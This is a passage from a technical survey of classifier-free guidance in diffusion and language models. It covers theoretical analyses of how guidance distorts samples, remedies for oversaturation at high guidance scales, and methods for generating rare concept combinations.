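This is surprising because the tilted distribution doesn't change with γ in this case. Every point in [α₁, α₂] belongs to the positive class with certainty, so the tilt favours none of them. The concentration at the edge comes entirely from the noisy stages, when the two classes overlap. Guidance pushes the sample past the far edge while its class is still uncertain. The sample then drifts back, but it reaches the edge so late that it has almost no time to move further in.

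The constants in the proof are so loose that the theorem gives no useful lower limit on the sample's position until γ has more than 400 digits. The evidence for ordinary guidance scales therefore comes from experiments. Chidambaram and colleagues ran simulations with data in two separate squares and saw samples gather on the far side of the requested square at small scales.

For overlapping Gaussians centred at −1 and 1, which have no edge, they prove that most samples end up at a distance of at least the order of √(γ − 1). In the simplest example, the centre of N(γ, 1) moves in proportion to γ. The push is weaker for the overlapping Gaussians because it fades once the class is clear.

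They also prove that for any level of score error above zero, however small, there are data distributions and score estimates within that error for which a large enough γ almost always produces a sample outside the data. This does not mean that every imperfect model fails in this way. In their construction, the estimates are exact except far from the data, where noisy training examples hardly ever fall, so mistakes there add almost nothing to the average error. Such a region is called off-manifold because ordinary inputs rarely or never reach it. Strong guidance pushes the sample out into this region, and the faulty score fails to bring it back.

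The experiments support this account for simple data but not for photographs. On handwritten digits, the average path for the digit 0 overshot and turned back at high scales. The best-looking results came at γ = 4, the largest scale tested that did not cause this reversal. On ImageNet tigers, the path never turned back, even at γ = 25. Chidambaram and colleagues suspect that this is because photographic classes are not cleanly separated. But they found pixel values outside the valid range at scales above 5, which fits the idea that strong guidance moves samples away from the data.

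*Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) restricts the edge result further by showing that, with many classes in many dimensions, guidance pushes only the classes on the outside of the whole collection to an edge. The original theorem couldn't show this because it covered two classes on a line, which are both on the outside.

### A closed form for several kinds of picture

A prompt usually allows several kinds of picture. If the prompt is "a horse", for example, the horse may face left or right. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solves a case like this exactly for the deterministic sampler. It models the conditional distribution as a mixture of Gaussians whose centres are equally far from a common point, and the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian centred on that point, with the same spread as each component.

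In Pfrommer and colleagues' model, the conditional distribution is therefore more detailed than the unconditional one. This can't happen if the unconditional distribution contains every condition's data, but they choose the model because of how trained networks behave. Pictures generated without a prompt are usually much worse than those generated with one, which suggests that the network learns only a crude unconditional score.

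In a one-dimensional example, the conditional distribution has equal components N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and the unconditional distribution is N(0, 1). Guidance multiplies each component's variance and its distance from zero by γ. At γ = 3, the components are centred at −9 and 9, each with a variance of 3.

This would be the final distribution if the sampler started from noise with a variance of 3. It actually starts from noise with a variance of 1, so starting points near zero are more common than the scaled mixture requires. The solution corrects for this by multiplying the density of the scaled mixture at each x by

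W(x) = √γ × exp(−½(γ − 1) z(x)²), with z(x) = Φ⁻¹(F(x)).

F(x) is the share of the scaled mixture that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a position on the standard normal curve. At γ = 3, W is 1.73 at x = 5.5, 1.10 at x = 9 and about 0.01 at x = 12.5, so each component loses its outer tail and shifts towards the centre. Half of the positive samples are below 8.1, and 95% are below 10.1.

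The tilted distribution also has peaks very close to −9 and 9, but each has a variance of about 1. Here the guided samples are more spread out than the tilted distribution, whereas in Bradley and Nakkiran's example they were more concentrated.

W is largest at the output the sampler would produce from zero noise, a starting picture in which every value is 0. In this symmetrical example that output is x = 0, where the scaled mixture has almost no density, so few samples land there. If the zero-noise output is a left-facing horse, guidance will make left-facing horses more common. But Pfrommer and colleagues prove that however large γ becomes, the reweighting is never narrower than a Gaussian as wide as one of the original components.

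They tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and models they trained on ImageNet. Higher guidance scales moved clusters of pictures outward along the predicted directions but had no net effect along random ones. The clusters also leaned inward, as the formula predicts.

For FLUX-Klein-9B, Pfrommer and colleagues chose prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two kinds at γ = 1, such as subjects facing left or right. As γ rose, the kind that matched the zero-noise picture became more common, but some variety remained even at high scales. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, because the theory predicts which kind should become more common. The evidence is slightly indirect because starting from exactly zero noise often produced badly distorted pictures, so they used random noise with its coarse structure removed instead.

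### Why the distortion can vanish in high dimension

The edge theorem and the other worked examples are one-dimensional, while a picture has hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues argue that guidance can be nearly harmless in high dimensions. They use exact scores and a random sampler on two equally common Gaussian classes whose centres move further apart as the number of dimensions grows. Guidance overshoots the class centre and shrinks the variance in two dimensions, but both effects are practically absent in 200 dimensions, even at γ = 16.

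In this explanation, generation has two phases. In the early phase the class is undecided, and guidance moves the sample towards the requested class faster. In the later phase the classes no longer overlap, q is almost zero, and the conditional and unconditional scores agree, so guidance has no effect and the rest is ordinary conditional sampling. In high dimension the class is decided while much of the noise remains, so the later phase is long enough to erase the overshoot.

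The random sampler matters for this result, because its fresh noise is what makes the sample lose its memory of the early push. A deterministic sampler has no such noise. If the classes have variance 1 and centres at −m and m along the line between them, the position x along that line follows

dx/du = 1 + (γ − 1)(1 − tanh(ux)),

as u runs from 0 to m. The distance m enters only as the stopping point, and the extra push is never negative, so moving the classes further apart can't reduce the overshoot. At γ = 16, a sample that starts at zero overshoots by about three standard deviations. In a space of many dimensions this is a small error compared with the distance between the classes, but it doesn't vanish.

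The classes must also be far apart. Two prompts whose images differ in every part may meet this condition, but prompts for a red zebra and a slightly darker red zebra probably don't, however many pixels the images have.

### Guidance for masked text

Some diffusion models generate text by starting with every token masked and revealing the tokens in random order. In these models, guidance changes the rates at which tokens appear by raising the conditional rate to the power γ and the unconditional rate to the power 1 − γ. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves the guided process exactly for texts of one and two tokens, assuming exact rates and no numerical error.

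When the output is a single token, guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution. Suppose the requested class uses tokens A and B equally often, and the only other class is equally common and uses B and C equally often. A is then twice as probable with the condition as without it, while B is equally probable either way. The share of A rises from 50% at γ = 1 to 80% at γ = 3 and 99% at γ = 7.5. As γ grows, the sampler stops using anything the class shares with other classes, even if it is a good example of the class.

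With two tokens, guidance no longer produces the tilted distribution. The guided rate for the first token to appear depends on how characteristic that token is by itself, not on how strongly the tilt would favour the texts that can follow. Grammar masking distorts a language model's output for a similar reason.

He and colleagues also find that guidance has no effect when the requested class shares no tokens with other classes at any position. In the edge theorem, guidance pushed samples to the far side even though the classes were just as separate, because adding noise to numbers makes separate classes overlap. Masking doesn't create this overlap, since it hides a token without turning it into a token of another class. Large scales still cause a numerical problem, because the tokens appear in a more sudden burst as the scale grows, which a sampler with a fixed number of steps tracks poorly.

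### Which assumptions fit an image generator

The results appear to conflict mainly because they make different assumptions:

| Result | Data | Unconditional score | Sampler | Effect of a larger γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge theorem | Two separate intervals | Exact | Deterministic | Samples gather at the far edge |
| Score-error theorem | Two separate intervals | Wrong far from the data | Deterministic | Samples can leave the data |
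| Closed form | Several Gaussians within one condition | Too simple | Deterministic | Components move outward and lean towards the zero-noise output |
| High dimension | Two distant Gaussians | Exact | Random | Distortion vanishes as dimension grows |
| Masked text | One or two tokens | Exact | Random | Shared outputs disappear |

The assumption about the unconditional score probably matters most for real image generators. If that score is accurate, the guidance term fades once the image clearly matches the prompt, and high dimension gives some protection. If it is too crude, the conditional and unconditional scores still differ after the content is settled, and guidance keeps pushing the image until the last step.

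Real models seem closer to the crude case. When Jiang and Ma generated 16 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the effective number of different pictures fell from 6.5 at γ = 3 to 5.2 at γ = 11. Strong guidance also causes visible defects such as oversaturated colours. But these findings don't isolate the effect of the unconditional score, because the sampler was deterministic and took only eight steps, and either could have contributed.

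Pfrommer and colleagues point out that their model may stop applying if unconditional generation improves, and that guidance might then help less. Developers could check this by improving only the unconditional score and keeping the prompts, the sampler and γ the same. If the crude unconditional score is the main cause of the outward shift, the shift should shrink.

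## Image defects at high guidance and the methods that reduce them

Too much guidance gives images harsh colours, turns smooth surfaces into flat blocks, breaks up outlines, and makes different samples for the same prompt look more alike. Guidance amplifies the differences between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, so it can also exaggerate features that nobody requested. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) reports the same problem in video, where it appears mainly as stronger colour.

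Researchers measure colour saturation by subtracting the smallest of each pixel's red, green and blue values from the largest, dividing by the largest, and averaging the results over the picture. A grey pixel scores 0 and a pure red one scores 1. *ReGain* (2026) adds two measures: contrast, which is how much the brightness varies, and the share of fine detail in the picture's signal. All three rise with too much guidance. The defects can also pass to models adapted to generated pictures. With the same guidance, a model adapted to generated pictures of a subject produced pictures with 18% more saturation, 22% more contrast and 13% more fine detail than one adapted to real photographs.

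### One sweep of the scale

Jiang and Ma raised γ from 3 to 23 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 photo captions and a deterministic sampler with eight steps:

| | γ = 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 | Real photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Match to prompt (CLIP) | 30.2 | 31.3 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Predicted human preference (ImageReward) | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.18 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
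| Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | 74.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 71.6 | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| Effective number of different pictures in 16 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.7 | – |

The pictures are less saturated than real photographs until γ passes 11, so some increase in saturation is an improvement. The variety figures are misleading at the highest values of γ, where they rise again because broken pictures differ in meaningless ways.

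Some of the damage comes from using few sampling steps. At γ = 23, going from 8 to 32 steps raised ImageReward from −0.33 to 0.29 and cut the Fréchet distance from 82.3 to 72.8, but saturation fell only from 0.47 to 0.45. Using a simplified model, Zhang (2026), in *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator*, attributes oversaturation in one-step sampling to numerical error. Jiang and Ma's figures suggest that numerical error explains much of the distortion in ordinary sampling but little of the excess colour.

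Scores that predict human preference can rise even as defects appear. *Guidance Matters* (2026) generated "An astronaut riding a horse" with Stable Diffusion XL at scales of 5.5, 10, 15 and 20. A widely used preference score, HPS v2, rose with each increase in scale, from 31.5 to 32.6, although the picture had visibly begun to degrade. People tend to like bright colours, so a score trained on their choices is higher for brightly coloured images.

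### Extrapolation off the manifold

With γ between 0 and 1, the guided noise estimate lies between the conditional and unconditional ones. Above 1 it lies beyond both, possibly off-manifold. According to Collins, Vice and colleagues (2026), in *CACFG*, the inventors of a method called CFG++ blame this extrapolation for oversaturated colour. CFG++ tries to avoid it at each step:

1. Mix the conditional and unconditional noise estimates, giving the conditional one a weight λ between 0 and 1.
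2. Use the mixture to estimate the clean picture.
3. Add noise back for the next step, using the unconditional estimate alone.

*Angle Domain Guidance* points out that this is the same as ordinary guidance with a scale that changes over time. If σ is the ratio of noise to signal before a step and σ′ the ratio after it, the equivalent scale is

γ = λ / (1 − σ′/σ),

which is λ divided by the fraction of the noise that the step removes. With λ = 0.6, a step that removes a tenth of the noise has γ = 6, while the last step, which removes all of it, has γ = 0.6. CFG++ therefore still extrapolates during much of the process. The formula also explains why, at λ = 0.2, CFG++ gave fairly normal colours with 10 steps but oversaturated ones with 40. Shorter steps remove less noise each, so the equivalent scale is higher.

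*Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (Luo, Yao and Li, 2026) gives a different reason why learned scores fail under guidance. Suppose an error in the score moves samples around a loop along which they are evenly spread. The distribution stays the same, so the error does no harm. Under guidance, the samples are no longer evenly spread along the loop, and the same error changes the distribution. For some mixtures of Gaussians, Luo and colleagues prove that errors of this kind eventually outweigh the other score errors as γ grows. Their method filters the circulating part out of each score estimate before guidance combines the estimates. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, objects seemed to keep their structure better under strong guidance, but this was judged by looking at examples.

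### Growth of the latent vector

Most current image generators run diffusion on a compressed code, the latent vector, which a decoder turns into pixels. *Angle Domain Guidance* measured the lengths of these vectors in Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 100 prompts. Higher guidance scales produced longer vectors, which decoded into more saturated images.

The geometry is simple. Suppose the estimates of the clean latent with and without the prompt both have length 10 and point 10 degrees apart. At γ = 7.5, guidance adds 6.5 times their difference to the conditional estimate, and the result has length 15.8. The remedy rotates the estimate instead:

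1. Estimate the clean latent with and without the prompt.
2. Measure the angle between the two estimates.
3. Turn the conditional estimate further away from the unconditional one by γ − 1 times that angle, up to a limit of 60 degrees.
4. Add noise back and continue.

In the example, the result has length 10.7. Adaptive projected guidance (APG) makes a smaller change by weakening the part of the guidance update that points along the current estimate, because that part changes only the estimate's length. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) measured this part at 50 to 60% of the update's length in a related method that guides a model with a weaker version of itself. Removing it raised the usable scale from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3. But the sideways part of an update also lengthens the vector, and in the example it would do so almost as much, to 15.1.

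*Angle Domain Guidance* compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with ten steps:

| ImageReward | γ = 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.59 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| APG | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| CFG++ (λ = γ/12.5) | 0.57 | −0.15 | −0.98 | −1.51 | −1.68 |

The CFG++ row can't be compared fairly with the others because its λ in the last column exceeds the intended maximum of 1. Even its best result, 0.57, was below the best for ordinary guidance.

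Length can't fully explain the defects, because a latent of reasonable length can evidently still point in a useless direction. Removing the 60-degree limit at γ = 8 lowered ImageReward from 0.97 to −0.78, even though the rotation formula still kept the vector at most √2 times as long as the conditional estimate.

Collins and colleagues limit the latent's length directly. Training pulls the latents of real pictures towards a standard normal distribution. If they followed it exactly, 95% would be shorter than 129 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 257 in Stable Diffusion XL. With ordinary guidance at γ = 7.5, 40% of the sampling paths exceeded the 95% limit. The method shrinks the guided estimate of the clean latent at any step where it is too long. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they set a lower limit early in sampling, when the estimate should be closer to an average.

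This correction matched or improved the Fréchet distance and measures of realism and variety on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at every scale from 5 to 15. On Stable Diffusion XL, it slightly reduced realism and variety at γ = 10 but helped at higher scales. HPS v2 scores fell, which Collins and colleagues attribute to the metric giving saturated pictures higher scores.

### Build-up of low-frequency signal

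Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, split the model's predictions into low frequencies, which carry broad areas of colour, and high frequencies, which carry edges and texture. Setting the high frequencies to zero removed detail but left the pictures oversaturated. Zeroing only the low-frequency areas that changed least from one step to the next reduced the oversaturation. Zeroing the fastest-changing low-frequency areas did not help and sometimes ruined the picture.

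Small, steady changes appear to add up. If a colour value on a scale from 0 to 1 starts at 0.5 and guidance adds 0.01 at each of 20 steps, it ends at 0.7. If guidance added 0.1 at each step, the value would reach 2.5, far outside the valid range. Changes that alternate in sign mostly cancel out, whatever their size.

Their method, LF-CFG, has four steps:

1. Separate the low frequencies of the conditional and unconditional predictions.
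2. Measure how much each location has changed since the previous step.
3. Mark every location whose change is less than one standard deviation above the average.
4. Halve the low-frequency signal at those locations when computing the guidance difference, and leave the rest alone.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 at γ = 10, LF-CFG reduced saturation from 0.44 to 0.36 and the Fréchet distance from 33.6 to 30.0, while APG reduced them to 0.41 and 32.7. LF-CFG also preserved more variety than ordinary guidance in SiT, a model that generates pictures for ImageNet labels. With ordinary guidance, recall, which estimates how much of the variety in real pictures the model covers, fell from 0.71 at γ = 3 to 0.44 at γ = 10. With LF-CFG, recall at γ = 10 was 0.60.

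The results link excess colour to low frequencies more convincingly than to slow-changing areas. The rule in step 3 marks most of the picture, about 84% if the changes follow a normal distribution. When Song and Lai marked only the slowest-changing areas in Stable Diffusion 3, saturation stayed at 0.44, the same as with ordinary guidance. LF-CFG may work mainly by weakening guidance on broad colour nearly everywhere.

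### Guidance at the wrong noise levels

Guidance may also do harm by being too strong at the start of sampling, when the picture is pure noise and gives the model no information about the final image. *MAMBO-G* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) shows that the guidance direction is then almost identical for every random starting point. It is the average picture for the prompt minus the average picture overall. A large γ pushes every sample strongly in this direction before the samples have any structure of their own.

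Interval guidance uses the scale γ between two chosen noise levels and turns guidance off at noisier and cleaner stages by setting the scale to 1. Jiang and Ma tested this with the total amount of guidance held constant, so a nominal γ of 7 became 11 within the middle 60% of the process. Variety on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 5.4 to 6.0 effective pictures, but saturation also rose slightly and the Fréchet distance worsened from 67.7 to 70.8. Using an interval without raising the scale inside it also reduces the total guidance, which could account for part of the benefit practitioners see.

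Jiang and Ma's own schedule comes from their formula for the guided distribution. Noise enters about 200 times faster at the noisy end than at the clean end, so a constant γ has most of its effect early. Their schedule makes γ − 1 proportional to

(1 − ᾱ) √ᾱ / β,

where β is the rate at which noise enters and ᾱ is the share of the variance that comes from the clean picture. Dividing by β evens out the effect over time. The factor √ᾱ reduces guidance while the picture is mostly noise, and 1 − ᾱ reduces it near the end, where errors in the score matter most.

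On Stable Diffusion XL at γ = 23, the schedule raised ImageReward from −0.72 to 0.40 and cut the Fréchet distance from 105 to 75. At γ = 7, ordinary guidance did better on both measures. The schedule makes high scales usable. Its best ImageReward was 0.42, compared with 0.21 for ordinary guidance, but its best Fréchet distance was no better than that of ordinary guidance.

MAMBO-G sets the scale separately for each picture. At every step it computes r, the length of the guidance difference divided by the length of the unconditional prediction, and uses

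γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1) exp(−αr).

With the default values γ_max = 10 and α = 8, the scale is 5.0 when r is 0.1 and 1.2 when r is 0.5. Setting the scale this way raised ImageReward from 0.12 to 1.08 on Qwen-Image with ten steps. Zhu and colleagues also report that it doubled the speed of Wan2.1, a video model with 14 billion parameters, at similar quality.

The defects in Qwen-Image were worse at high resolution. With ordinary guidance, ImageReward fell from 0.63 for pictures 512 pixels wide to 0.20 at 1,024, but it stayed above 1 with MAMBO-G. This contrasts with the theoretical result that distortion vanishes in high dimensions, though that result assumed exact scores and a random sampler.

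### Whether the remedies tell the explanations apart

The success of a remedy is weak evidence for the explanation behind it, because several remedies do nearly the same thing. CFG++ was designed to keep samples on the manifold, but it amounts to a schedule for γ, as does interval guidance. Collins and colleagues derive ordinary guidance, CFG++ and interval guidance from a single optimisation problem, changing only the penalty for moving at each noise level.

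Zhu and colleagues tested how much of MAMBO-G's gain comes from timing alone. They averaged its guidance scale over all pictures at each step and applied that fixed schedule to every picture. ImageReward rose from 0.12 to 0.83, about three quarters of the full gain. Rescaling the guided prediction to limit its size, with no change in timing, raised ImageReward to 0.73. Combining MAMBO-G with rescaling gave 1.12, barely more than MAMBO-G alone. The two methods probably correct many of the same defects, although ImageReward may also have been near its ceiling.

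*Guidance Matters* tests whether a method only changes the strength of guidance. It takes the part of the method's update that lies along the ordinary guidance direction, calculates which γ would produce it, and compares the method with ordinary guidance at that γ. In this comparison, most of the eight methods tested, including CFG++, lost much of their apparent advantage. One was a deliberately useless method that blanks out random words of the prompt, which had also scored well before the correction.

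A fair test of a method designed for high scales compares it with ordinary guidance at its best scale. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, rotation reached an ImageReward of 0.97, while ordinary guidance reached 0.84 at γ = 3.5. This gain of 0.13 is much smaller than the difference of 1.1 at γ = 10. The choice of scale also depends on the prompt. For rare concepts in Stable Diffusion 3, *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) found that images matched the prompt poorly at scales of 1 and 2 and were distorted at 9 and 10.

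The defects may not share a single cause. Extra steps repaired distorted shapes and interval guidance restored variety, but neither corrected the colour. LF-CFG improved both colour and variety, but Song and Lai's zeroing tests, the most direct evidence for the low-frequency explanation, focused on oversaturation. To separate the explanations, researchers could fix the schedule and the effective scale, then restore only the length of the latent in one run and weaken only the low frequencies in another. If restoring the length removed the excess colour while the low frequencies kept their relative strength, the low-frequency explanation would lose much of its support.

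### Guidance in language models

Classifier-free guidance needs only a prediction with the prompt and one without it, so it can also steer an ordinary language model. Sanchez and colleagues (2023) applied it in this way in *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. If u_c and u_∅ are a token's logits with and without the prompt, the guided logit is

u_γ = u_∅ + γ (u_c − u_∅).

After softmax, this gives exactly the tilted distribution for the next token. Exaggerated features and loss of variety have direct counterparts here, but oversaturation does not, because there are no noise levels to get wrong and no latent image to drift outside its normal range.

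Suppose an instruction to use emojis raises the probability of an emoji in the middle of a sentence from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and leaves the other tokens almost unchanged. Each increase of 1 in γ then multiplies the emoji's odds by 100, so its probability is 0.01% at γ = 1, 1% at γ = 2, 50% at γ = 3 and 99% at γ = 4. The model correctly gave the emoji a very low probability even with the instruction, but guidance amplifies the hundredfold increase. This would cause over-steering similar to the row of emojis that replaced an explanation of machine learning.

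These starting probabilities are invented, so the example doesn't show how often the problem occurs. A simple safeguard would be to apply guidance only to tokens whose probability given the prompt is above some threshold, such as 1%. That would exclude the emoji in mid-sentence but still favour one at the end, where it fits. Whole texts would still not follow the tilted distribution, for the same reason as with grammar masking.

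The text already generated could limit the damage or prolong it. After several emojis, the model predicts more of them even without the instruction, so its predictions with and without the instruction differ less and guidance weakens. But both predictions are now continuing a text full of emojis, so lowering γ at that point would not return the text to the explanation.

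## Rare and unseen combinations

In *DCR* (2026), Kang and Zwicker asked Mochi, an open video model, for a snowy beach with waves, and it produced a sunny beach without snow. A request for a rainbow at night gave a rainbow in daylight, and a request for a glowing clay pot gave a glowing sphere. Kang and Zwicker call this default completion. Language models do something similar when they answer an altered riddle as if it were the original.

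The test had 400 prompts for scenes that are physically possible but rare. GPT-4o judged that 47% of Mochi's videos, 38% of HunyuanVideo's and 52% of CogVideoX's showed the common version of the scene instead. When Kang and Zwicker replaced "a snowy beach" with "a tropical beach", Mochi's video looked much the same, so "snowy" apparently had little effect.

Mochi's training data presumably included plenty of snow pictures and plenty of beach pictures. But pictures of snow on a beach lie in a region where ordinary pictures of either rarely fall, so the model's score estimates may be inaccurate there.

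### Two sources of error

Soiffer and colleagues study this problem in a form that allows exact calculation. Suppose a model has learned the distribution of empty rooms, P₀, of rooms with a couch, P₁, and of rooms with a painting, P₂. If each object changes the room in its own way, rooms with both should follow

P(x) ∝ P₁(x) × P₂(x) / P₀(x).

The score of this combination is the score for P₁ plus the score for P₂ minus the score for P₀. The usual shortcut, like guidance, combines the scores this way at every noise level, so it generally doesn't sample from the intended distribution.

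Soiffer and colleagues divide the resulting error into two parts. Sampling error is the gap between what the sampler produces and the true combination of the model's learned distributions. Score error is the gap between that combination and the one the real distributions would give. The total error is at most the sum of the two.

Their simplest example has sampling error only. It gives equal weight to two normal distributions with mean 0 and variances ε and 1/ε, so the target is proportional to the square root of the product of their densities. Its variance is

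1 / (½ × 1/ε + ½ × ε) = 2ε / (1 + ε²).

At ε = 0.1 the correct variance is about 0.2, but a deterministic sampler that averages the two scores produces a variance of 1. The sampler turns noise into data by rescaling it, and averaging the scores averages the logarithms of the scale factors. The sampler's variance is therefore the geometric mean of the two variances, which is √(0.1 × 10) = 1 here and stays 1 for every ε. At ε = 0.01 the correct variance is 0.02, so the error grows from fivefold to fiftyfold, even though every score is exact.

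The shortcut of adding scores gives exactly the right distribution when the conditions affect separate parts of the picture, such as a couch on the floor and a painting on the wall, provided the scores are exact and the sampler is random. A couch and a coffee table don't affect separate parts, because both take up space on the same floor.

### When correcting the sampler makes things worse

Feynman-Kac correction is a way to reduce sampling error. It generates many samples, called particles, at once and gives each a weight that tracks the difference between the shortcut and the correct process. It then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights.

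Soiffer and colleagues tested combining two conditions on points in a plane. In one setting, the base distribution has a variance of 1 in both directions. One condition raises the horizontal variance to 10, and the other raises the vertical variance to 10. The combination should therefore have a variance of 10 in both directions. About 12% of correct samples would lie more than 3 units from zero in both directions, compared with about one in 1,100 points in the training data for either condition.

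Changing the variance of the base distribution gave three more settings. The table shows the distance from the correct distribution (lower is better), with learned scores from a model trained on 10,000 samples:

| Effects of the conditions | Target region in training data | Learned scores, no correction | Learned scores, 256 particles | Exact scores, no correction | Exact scores, 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
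| Separate | Common | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Overlapping | Common | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Separate | Rare | 0.39 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Overlapping | Rare | 0.85 | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

In the last row, correction works very well with exact scores but more than triples the error with learned ones. The method computes the weights from the scores, so when the scores are wrong, it copies the wrong particles. When the effects are separate, there is no sampling error to correct, and the weights differ only because of score error.

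In the last row, most of the distance of 0.85 before correction comes from sampling error, since exact scores also give 0.64 without correction. Score error matters there mainly because it prevents the correction from working. A little correction can still help when the scores have errors. On a more complicated target made of several clusters, using 16 particles reduced the distance from 3.96 to 2.17, but using 256 raised it again to 2.67.

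An experiment with realistic pictures of rooms is harder to interpret. When the training data contained many rooms with both a couch and a table, the shortcut often left one out, but using 16 particles largely fixed this. In the harder version, 95% of the base pictures were empty rooms, and no sample contained both a couch and a table. Soiffer and colleagues count this as a failure because they expect nearly every correct sample to contain both.

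Their proportions don't seem to support that expectation. Rooms with both objects make up about 1.7% of each training distribution, so the formula gives them a weight of 0.017 × 0.017 / 0.017, or 0.017. Rooms with only a couch and rooms with only a table each get 0.95 × 0.017 / 0.017, or 0.95. A perfect sampler would therefore show both objects in fewer than 1% of pictures, so the missing objects are not evidence of score error, though the severe warping in the samples still is.

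Soiffer and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that in some settings no technique applied only during sampling can efficiently produce the right combination. The conjecture covers only diffusion models that learn scores for the observed conditions with a standard objective and have no design or training aimed at new combinations. Soiffer and colleagues suggest that models working on latent vectors, models that represent objects separately, or special later training might do better. Most current image generators already use latent vectors, so these experiments don't test them directly.

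### Why a larger guidance scale may not help

An operator who sees no snow on the beach will probably raise γ. Whether this helps depends on how much the model has responded to the word "snowy".

Guidance can amplify a model's weak response to a rare word, but it can't create a response that is missing. Suppose that without a prompt, 1% of a model's pictures show an ordinary beach and 0.01% a snowy one. If the prompt "a snowy beach" makes both kinds 99 times as common, the model has responded only to "beach", and ordinary beaches stay 100 times as common as snowy ones in the tilted distribution at every γ. If the prompt instead leads to 90% ordinary beaches and 10% snowy ones, each increase of 1 in γ multiplies the odds of snow by about 11. The share of snowy beaches then rises from 10% at γ = 1 to 55% at γ = 2 and 93% at γ = 3.

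*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model trained to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels could draw smaller and larger ones. Guidance scales up to 4 raised the largest radius the model could draw from 22 to 24 pixels. At scales of 10 and above, fewer than 10% of the circles outside the training range were the right size. This shows that strong guidance can make a model worse at going beyond its training data, but the test covered only one model and one property, and an unseen size is a different problem from an unseen combination.

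### Comparing the request with its common version

Ordinary guidance compares a prompt with no prompt at all, so for "a hairy octopus" it amplifies the octopus along with the hair. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, add a comparison with "an octopus". Their method, CI-Diff, uses the noise estimate

ε = ε_guided + s × (ε_rare − ε_common),

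where ε_guided is the result of ordinary guidance, and s sets how strongly to amplify the unusual attribute. Of the values from 0 to 9, s = 5 gave the best average results. At 9 the octopus lost its shape.

To protect the shape, CI-Diff first generates a picture of an ordinary octopus, removes the background and extracts the outline. It then uses the outline as an extra input for the middle 80% of the process.

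The researchers used RareBench, which has 40 prompts in each of eight categories. Five categories concern one object with an unusual property, shape, texture, action or mixture of these, and three concern several objects. A language model scored how well each picture showed the unusual attributes, from 0 to 100. These are the averages over the categories in each group:

| | One object | Several objects |
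|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 52 | 36 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 69 | 58 |
| Stable Diffusion XL with CI-Diff | 78 | 60 |
| Flux (schnell version) | 77 | 78 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79 | 79 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with CI-Diff | 91 | 84 |

CI-Diff helps much more with single objects than with relations between objects, where it raised the score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 only from 74 to 76.5. You can easily remove "hairy" from a prompt and compare the results, but a strange relation between two objects has no such obvious common version.

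The comparison with a common object accounts for only part of the gain. Replacing "an octopus" with a blank prompt turns the extra term into ordinary guidance at a higher scale. That version also beat plain Stable Diffusion 3.5, so some of the improvement must come from stronger guidance or the outline. Naming the common object gave the best results overall.

Kang and Zwicker's method, also called DCR, makes a more selective change:

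1. A language model rewrites the prompt as its common version.
2. At each step, the video model computes a guidance update for the rare prompt, Δ_rare, and a weaker one for the common prompt, Δ_common.
3. The difference a = Δ_common − Δ_rare gives the direction towards the common scene.
4. If Δ_rare points partly in that direction, the method removes some or all of that part.

The corrected update is

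Δ = Δ_rare − α × (a · Δ_rare / ‖a‖²) × a,

where α rises from 0 to 1 between 20% and 80% of the way through sampling. As a simple example, suppose each update has one component for "beach" and one for "snow", with Δ_rare = (4, 4) and Δ_common = (9, 0). Then a = (5, −4), and at α = 1 the corrected update is about (3.5, 4.4). The push towards snow is stronger and the push towards a beach is weaker.

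DCR reduced the share of Mochi's videos that fell back on the common scene from 47% to 31%, with no measurable loss of visual quality. Kang and Zwicker also tried the common version as a negative prompt, which makes guidance push away from everything in it. This reduced the share only to 44% and produced some nearly black frames, because the common and rare scenes overlap in most of their content.

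DCR can also remove too much. In 29% of the remaining failures that Kang and Zwicker examined, it had removed content that the requested scene needed. The correction was too weak in 25% and effectively inactive in 24%. The size and direction of the guidance updates were almost the same in successful and failed videos, so those measurements would not have predicted the failures. The evaluation also depends heavily on language models. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the common prompts, and no people rated the videos.

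### Ordinary combinations that lose an object

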